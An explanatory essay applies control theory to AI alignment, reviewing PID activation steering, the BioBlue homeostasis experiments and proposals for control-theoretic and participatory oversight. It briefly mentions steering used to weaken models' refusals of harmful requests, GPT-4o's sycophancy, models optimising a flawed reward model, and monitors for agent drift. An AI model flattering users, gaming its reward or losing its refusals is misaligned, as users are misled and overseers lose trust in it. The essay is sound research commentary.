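The *internal model principle*, which the control theorists Francis and Wonham published in 1976, is more specific about what a regulator must contain. The thermostat shows why a regulator must contain anything at all. With an accurate thermometer, it returns the room to the set point after someone opens and shuts a window. But if the room loses d degrees at every step, the heating balances the loss only when the room is d/K degrees below the set point. With d = 1 and K = 0.5, the room settles at 18 degrees instead of 20.

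Engineers can remove this error, without specifying the size of the loss, by making the heating also depend on a running total of past errors. While the room is too cold, the total grows and so does the heating. When the extra heating equals the loss, the error is zero and the total stops changing, but it keeps the heater supplying 1 degree per step.

A stored number can reproduce a constant loss but not a changing one. Suppose the room loses 0, 1, 2 and 1 degrees over the four quarters of each day. To hold the temperature perfectly, the thermostat must supply the same amounts at the same times. But perfect regulation leaves no error to respond to, so the thermostat must keep time using an internal process that repeats every day.

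In a linear system, responses are proportional to inputs. Francis and Wonham proved that a regulator for such a system can work perfectly despite small changes in the system only if it uses feedback from the quantity it regulates and contains a copy of the process that generates the disturbances and the desired values. Wonham (2018) asserts the same for a very general class of systems, including nonlinear ones.

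*The Internal Model Principle*, an explanatory post, sets out the strong assumptions that the more abstract version needs. While the system is in a good state, the regulator's next state must depend only on its own present state. An observer who watched only the regulator must also be able to work out the whole system's starting state. Under these assumptions, each state the system can occupy during good regulation corresponds to a different regulator state, and the two change together.

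Conant and Ashby's mapping needs no memory because their regulator observes the whole state each time. Francis and Wonham's regulator works from errors, so it must contain a model of the disturbance's pattern. It doesn't need a detailed model of the room, and its internal model doesn't correct a faulty thermometer. With the lamp next to the thermometer and a steady loss of 1 degree per step, the basic thermostat settles at 17 degrees. A thermostat that also uses a running total of its errors settles at exactly 19. Better control of the reading brings the room more precisely to r − b, the target minus the error the lamp adds to the reading.

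### Acting on a poor model, or on none

A thermostat that responds only to errors can't act until the temperature is already wrong. Conant and Ashby use a cow to illustrate the alternative. The cow's brain can respond to cooled blood by making the body produce more heat, but it can also act earlier. When ice-cold air blows past the cow, nerves in the skin detect the cold, and the temperature in its brain rises without falling first. Conant and Ashby consider responding to errors "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because it always leaves some variation. According to the internal model principle, however, the errors from a disturbance with a regular pattern can eventually shrink to zero.

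Responding to causes requires a model of their effects, and that model may be poor. Suppose a cold front is about to cool a room by 2 degrees. With no forecast, the temperature drops by 2 degrees. If the thermostat instead warms the room in advance by the drop it forecasts, the error is the difference between the forecast and 2 degrees. Any forecast between 0 and 4 degrees is better than none, but with a forecast of 5, the thermostat overheats the room by 3 degrees.

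Feedback limits the harm from poor forecasts. If forecast errors add 1 degree of unwanted heat at every step, the room is 10 degrees too warm after ten steps without correction. With an accurate thermometer and a regulator that corrects half the measured error at each step (K = 0.5), the error never exceeds 2 degrees. A regulator can do well with a poor model of the world, or almost none, as long as it measures the results correctly and soon enough.

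The thermostat can't make up for a poor model of its own sensor in the same way. Suppose it corrects for the lamp by subtracting an estimate of the bias from each reading. If the true bias is 1 degree and the estimate is 0.6, the room settles at 19.6, which is better than 19 without a correction. If the estimate is 2.5, the room settles at 21.5, which is worse. The corrected reading is 20 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which estimate is better. Evidence about a human evaluator's bias likewise has to come from elsewhere, such as a few cases that someone inspects in full.

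Designers can easily forget to provide such a source. *Cybernetics* (1996), a sceptical set of notes on the field, argued that its useful ideas had long since become common knowledge. In 2021 the author added that it had been too optimistic to assume that everyone who needed an effective feedback channel knew they needed one. For example, OpenAI's launch tests for the GPT-4o update had no such channel for sycophancy.

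Wiener wrote that the scientist's belief that incomplete knowledge is better than none doesn't always justify using new powers as fast as possible. The thermostat with the delayed reading is an example. At K = 0.5 it brings a cold room close to 20 degrees, but at K = 1.5, with the same information, it leaves the room more than 10 degrees colder after five steps than if it had stayed off.

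## Feedback controllers and set points in current AI systems

A thermostat has a thermometer, a target temperature and a heater whose effect engineers understand. Researchers who want to control an AI system the same way have to find an equivalent of each.

### Steering a model's internal state

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, which the next layer takes as input. *Activation steering* changes a model's behaviour without retraining by adding a chosen list of numbers, called a direction, to the activations while the model runs.

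Engineers often find the direction by comparing two sets of texts, such as harmless and toxic ones. They run both sets through the model and average each set's activations at every layer. The direction at layer k, written r(k), is the average for the wanted texts minus the average for the unwanted ones.

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, point out that common steering methods work like a basic thermostat, with layers in place of time steps. The set point is the average activation of the wanted texts, r(k) is the error, and the correction is proportional to the error. Such a controller leaves a lasting error if something keeps pushing the activations away from the set point. They therefore use a *PID controller*, a standard device in industry whose correction u(k) has a proportional, an integral and a derivative term:

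u(k) = K_p · r(k) + K_i · Σ r(j) + K_d · (r(k) − r(k−1)),

where the sum runs over all earlier layers and the three K's are gains.

- The proportional term responds to the present error.
- The integral term responds to the running total of past errors, which is how the thermostat made up for a steady loss of heat.
- The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, and weakens the correction when the error is already shrinking.

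Suppose the error is a single number that starts at 4, and every layer adds 1 to it. The table compares a proportional controller (K_p = 0.5) with one that also has an integral term (K_i = 0.2).

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, proportional only | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Error, with integral term | 4 | 3 | 1.7 | −0.5 | −1.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

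The integral term removes the lasting error of 2, but it overshoots first because its accumulated total takes several layers to shrink. The derivative term is meant to limit this overshoot. For example, when the error falls from 3 to 1.7, a K_d of 0.3 reduces the next correction by about 0.4.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that the integral term cancels the part of a disturbance that steering can reach, provided the gains are small enough, and that the derivative term doesn't make the first overshoot larger. They saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, and in an untrained 150-layer network. Proportional steering left a lasting error, the integral term removed it but caused overshoot, and the derivative term reduced the overshoot.

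### Less toxic text

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether better control of the activations changes what a model writes. They gave two models 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, and compared PID steering with six other steering methods, two of them in two versions. They measured the share of toxic answers with both a trained classifier and a language model acting as judge.

| Model and measure | No steering | Best other method | PID steering |
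|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, classifier | 4.17% | 0.68% | 0.51% |
| Gemma2-2B, judge | 13.42% | 3.23% | 2.90% |
| Llama3-8B, classifier | 5.80% | 1.21% | 0.72% |
| Llama3-8B, judge | 15.00% | 5.09% | 4.36% |

Compared with no steering, toxicity fell by a factor of about eight as measured by the classifier, but only 3.4 to 4.6 as measured by the judge. The best other method in all four rows was the proportional controller that PID steering extends, so the last two columns show what the integral and derivative terms add. That gain is modest, and the error ranges of the two methods overlap in every row.

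Steering also had side effects. Gemma's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 53.1% to 51.3%, and Llama's from 65.3% to 64.5%. Gemma also predicted ordinary Wikipedia text worse than under any other method. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the gains one at a time and may have missed better combinations.

The two sets of texts stand in for human values here. If the harmless texts are also shorter or blander than the toxic ones, those differences are part of r(k), and a controller that removes more of the error also removes more of those differences. A thermostat has the same problem when its thermometer is next to a lamp. The method works for any target its operator chooses, and Nguyen and colleagues also used it to weaken models' refusals of harmful requests.

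The feedback also runs only from layer to layer, using averages over the two sets of texts. Once engineers have calculated the corrections, the model applies the same ones to every prompt, whatever effect its answers have, so the loop is open from a user's point of view.

### Objectives in which more can be worse

A set point can also be part of the objective. In biology, *homeostasis* is the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within a healthy range. A *homeostatic objective* rewards a system for keeping a quantity near a target and penalises it for too much as well as too little.

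Suppose the family's assistant orders milk and bread, and the family wants 4 litres and 4 loaves in the house, because anything more goes off. A simple homeostatic objective is

score = −(milk − 4)² − (bread − 4)².

| Litres of milk | Loaves of bread | Total items | Homeostatic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 | −2 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | −32 |
| 12 | 4 | 16 | −64 |

An assistant that maximised the total would score the first three rows equally and the last row highest. Under the homeostatic objective, the first loaf raises the score by 7, the fourth raises it by 1 and the fifth lowers it by 1. The assistant therefore gains most by meeting whichever need is furthest from its target, and gains nothing by ordering more once it has met both.

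A set point limits optimisation pressure by giving the system a level at which to stop, whereas a quantilizer limits how much more likely an unusual action can become. A set point doesn't protect anything the objective leaves out. If money runs short, an assistant told to keep 4 litres of milk in the house could still cancel the music lessons to pay for it. But it would have reason to free up only enough money for 4 litres, whereas an assistant that minimises bills always has a reason to cut one more thing. The limit works only if the target is within reach, because an assistant told to keep four loaves of bread will keep looking if it can never find the fourth.

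### Language models that lose the target

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can pursue objectives like this over long runs. They explained each task to Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small commercial models, and ran ten trials of 100 steps. At each step, the model chose how much to consume or harvest and then saw the result. In the homeostatic tasks, each level also moved up or down by a small random amount.

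| Task | What the models did |
|---|---|
| Harvest a resource that regrows | GPT-4o mini harvested too little, Claude 3.5 Haiku too much |
| Keep one level near its target | Both mostly succeeded |
| Keep two levels near their targets | Both pushed one level far above its target |
| Collect two resources, each worth less the more one has | Both collected one and neglected the other |

In one run of the third task, both targets were 100. From step 31, GPT-4o mini consumed 15 units of the second resource, then 20, then 25, and with a few interruptions it kept raising its consumption by 5 units per step. By step 99 it was consuming 325. The level of the second resource ended 10,978 above its target, while the first was only 3 away.

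Doing nothing would have been far better. The random changes in the published part of this run never exceeded 7 units per step, and at that rate a level could drift by at most 700 units in 100 steps. A simple rule of consuming only what was missing would never by itself have pushed a level above its target.

The models seemed to understand the task, since many runs went well at first. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets for about 40 steps before it began to overconsume, so it would have passed a 40-step test. In the fourth task, Claude 3.5 Haiku initially split its effort between the two resources, but from step 11 onwards it put everything into the first and finished with 1,076 units of that resource and 154 of the other. Explicit instructions to balance the two resources improved the results but did not prevent such failures.

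Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, which they did not test. A model might continue the pattern of its own recent actions instead of responding to the current level. They kept the models' earlier actions in view to expose such weaknesses, although the task didn't require it. Models might also fall back on maximising because reinforcement learning usually rewards it. If training adds up the rewards for different goals, a model can also do well by pursuing one goal and ignoring another.

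Pihlakas and Kuriakose's runs show that a model can receive a set point, act on it correctly for dozens of steps and then abandon it. The runs don't show how often this happens or whether newer models do it, because the published results are selected failures without failure rates, and both models date from 2024. The models also received their homeostatic objectives as instructions, not as a training reward. Pihlakas and Kuriakose expect that training with set points or diminishing returns would make balance the best strategy, but that is still a hypothesis.

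### Formal control theory for alignment

Other researchers want to apply control theory or cybernetics to whole AI systems. Their proposals are research programmes, and the three discussed here report no experiments.

Perrier (2025) argues in *Out of Control* that formal control theory should be central to alignment. Most safety tests show how a particular model behaved under particular conditions, whereas control theory can sometimes prove that a system will stay within limits across a range of conditions. He divides an AI system into ten layers, from physical hardware up to society, each with its own quantities to measure and adjust. He wants researchers to say which layer a safety measure acts on and how it affects the other layers. For example, badly chosen training data could undermine a filter that checks a model's answers.

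His toy model connects two of these layers, training and behaviour:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + ξ(t)

y(t) = c · w(t) + v(t).

Here w is the list of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and u is the update a controller applies to them. The score y measures some behaviour, such as toxicity, and c describes how the weights affect that score. Training adds random noise ξ, and measurement adds random noise v. The controller receives only y and is designed to keep it near a target without making the weights or the updates too large.

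For a single weight with c = 1, let all values be distances from the target. If the training noise has a variance of 1 and the measurement noise a variance of 2, the best estimate of the weight moves halfway from its predicted value to each new reading. If the penalty on a squared update is twice the penalty on a squared deviation, the best update removes half the estimated deviation. So if the predicted value is 0 and the reading is 4, the controller estimates a deviation of 2 and moves the weight by 1 toward the target. The controller discounts the reading because the measurement is noisy, and corrects only part of the estimated deviation because large updates are penalized.

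A theorem called the *separation principle* guarantees that engineers can work out the estimate and the correction separately and still get the best possible combination. The guarantee holds when the equations are linear, the noise is normally distributed, and the engineers know c and the size of the noise. But a real language model has billions of weights, and their effect on behaviour is far from linear.

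Even in the toy model, the controller can't correct a constant bias in the score. Perrier takes the score and its target as given, so his model shows how to regulate a measured behaviour but not whether that behaviour is the right one to measure.

### A regulator of regulators

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a field called "agent cybernetics" for language models that carry out long tasks with tools. It describes RLHF as regulation at two levels. The language model is a regulator that chooses actions in response to its situation, and the reward model is a second regulator that changes how the first one chooses.

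From this they conclude that the reward model limits how much the system can improve. If the reward model is inaccurate or covers too few situations, a larger language model will only get better at earning high scores from a flawed reward model. They therefore expect developers to gain more from improving the reward model than from putting the same effort into scaling up the language model. Gao and colleagues' experiments fit this view, since larger reward models gave better results while the larger language model gained less from tuning. But those experiments did not compare equal amounts of effort.

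Wang and colleagues also propose two loops to stop a system from drifting away from its task. The fast loop shows the model the original task again at regular intervals, for example every 20 to 50 steps in programming. If the same requirements are still not being met after repeated reminders, the slow loop revises the goal or asks a person.

One proposal would give the system reminders and add a monitor that looks for suspicious patterns in its recent actions. The *BioBlue* tasks could test both ideas. A monitor could easily detect a model that consumes 20, 25 and then 30 units when it should consume nothing. Reminders are less certain to help, because the models in those tasks still saw how far they were from the target and ignored it.

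Wang and colleagues would require a person's approval for commands that can't be undone, such as deleting a database, however confident the system is. The same kind of rule can protect against an overconfident assistant in the off-switch game.

### Putting the people affected inside the loop

In all these designs, someone chooses the target before the controller starts. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) object to treating that choice as settled. They argue that much alignment research assumes people's values already exist in a definite form that a system could discover with enough data. In their view, values such as safety emerge from how a system, its users and the institutions around it interact.

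*Normative uncertainty* means that an answer exists but the system hasn't learned it yet, whereas *normative indeterminacy* means that the people concerned haven't reached an answer. For example, an assistant may not know whether two parents would give up the gym to keep music lessons. If they have already decided, it can ask them or work out the answer from their choices. If they have never discussed it and would disagree, no amount of data about their past choices can provide the answer, because they still have to decide.

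Some of these decisions are what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls *hard choices*, in which neither option is better than the other but the two aren't equally good either. If they were equally good, a small improvement to one would make it the better option. A parent torn between music lessons and visits to a grandparent would probably still be torn if the lessons became €5 cheaper. A value model that gives each option a single number can't represent a hard choice, because two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

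Dobbe and colleagues therefore want developers to give the people affected ways to challenge what a system is for, whom it serves and how to judge it. They pay particular attention to *dissent*, which they define as deliberate feedback unlike anything the system has received before. Standard training tends to suppress such feedback. If 99 people approve of a new bus timetable and one objects because she can no longer reach her dialysis appointments, a reward model fitted to all 100 judgements will score the timetable highly. In Dobbe and colleagues' process, her objection would be a reason to reconsider the objective.

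### What the controller would have to measure

To design a controller, engineers usually specify the system's *state variables* (the quantities that describe it), its *dynamics* (how those quantities change in response to actions), and a sensor that measures those quantities. Researchers have not agreed on any of these for human values. The table shows what each work uses instead.

| Work | What the controller regulates | Sensor | Source of the target | Evidence |
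|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | A model's activations | Average difference between two sets of texts | Whoever chooses the texts | Proofs and experiments |
| Pihlakas and Kuriakose | Resource levels | Exact numbers | Task instructions | Experiments |
| Perrier | Weights and a behaviour score | The noisy score | A policy | Toy model |
| Wang and colleagues | An AI agent's actions and goals | Tool results, or a reward model | The user's task | Argument |
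| Dobbe and colleagues | A system and its social setting | Objections from people affected | Deliberation | Argument |

Only the first two rows contain experiments, and in both the researchers could define the state and the sensor themselves. These experiments show how well a controller or a language model tracks a target that someone has already expressed in numbers.

Perrier answers the objection that AI systems are too complex by noting that control theory has long dealt with uncertain systems. Engineers can use approximate models, plan a few steps ahead and design for the worst case within stated limits. This is a good answer to the problem of not knowing a system's exact dynamics, since even a simple thermostat works without an exact model.

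A worst-case design is a weaker answer to the lack of a sensor, because it covers only the errors its designer thought to include. If nobody has thought of flood cover, the design doesn't limit how much of it the family can lose. Perrier also notes, correctly, that Goodhart's law affects every method that optimises a measure, but this shows only that control theory shares the problem.

Wang and colleagues argue that a controller doesn't need to know how its environment works internally, because it can learn by trying actions and observing what happens. They rank tasks by how good this feedback is. Programming comes first, because tests show immediately whether code works, and automated research comes last, because its feedback is sparse and slow. Life advice is closer to research, since its results may take months to appear and the person may never connect them with the advice. Wang and colleagues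 answer the complaint that cybernetics is too abstract to be useful by saying that their recommendations are specific enough to be proven wrong, which so far is only a reason to test them.

Dobbe and colleagues in effect accept the objection. They argue that people need a way to object and someone with the power to respond, but don't need to agree on a list of variables in advance. The people affected then become part of the sensor, which detects only problems they notice. They can object to obvious flattery from GPT-4o, but not to the omission of a clause about flood cover that they never saw.
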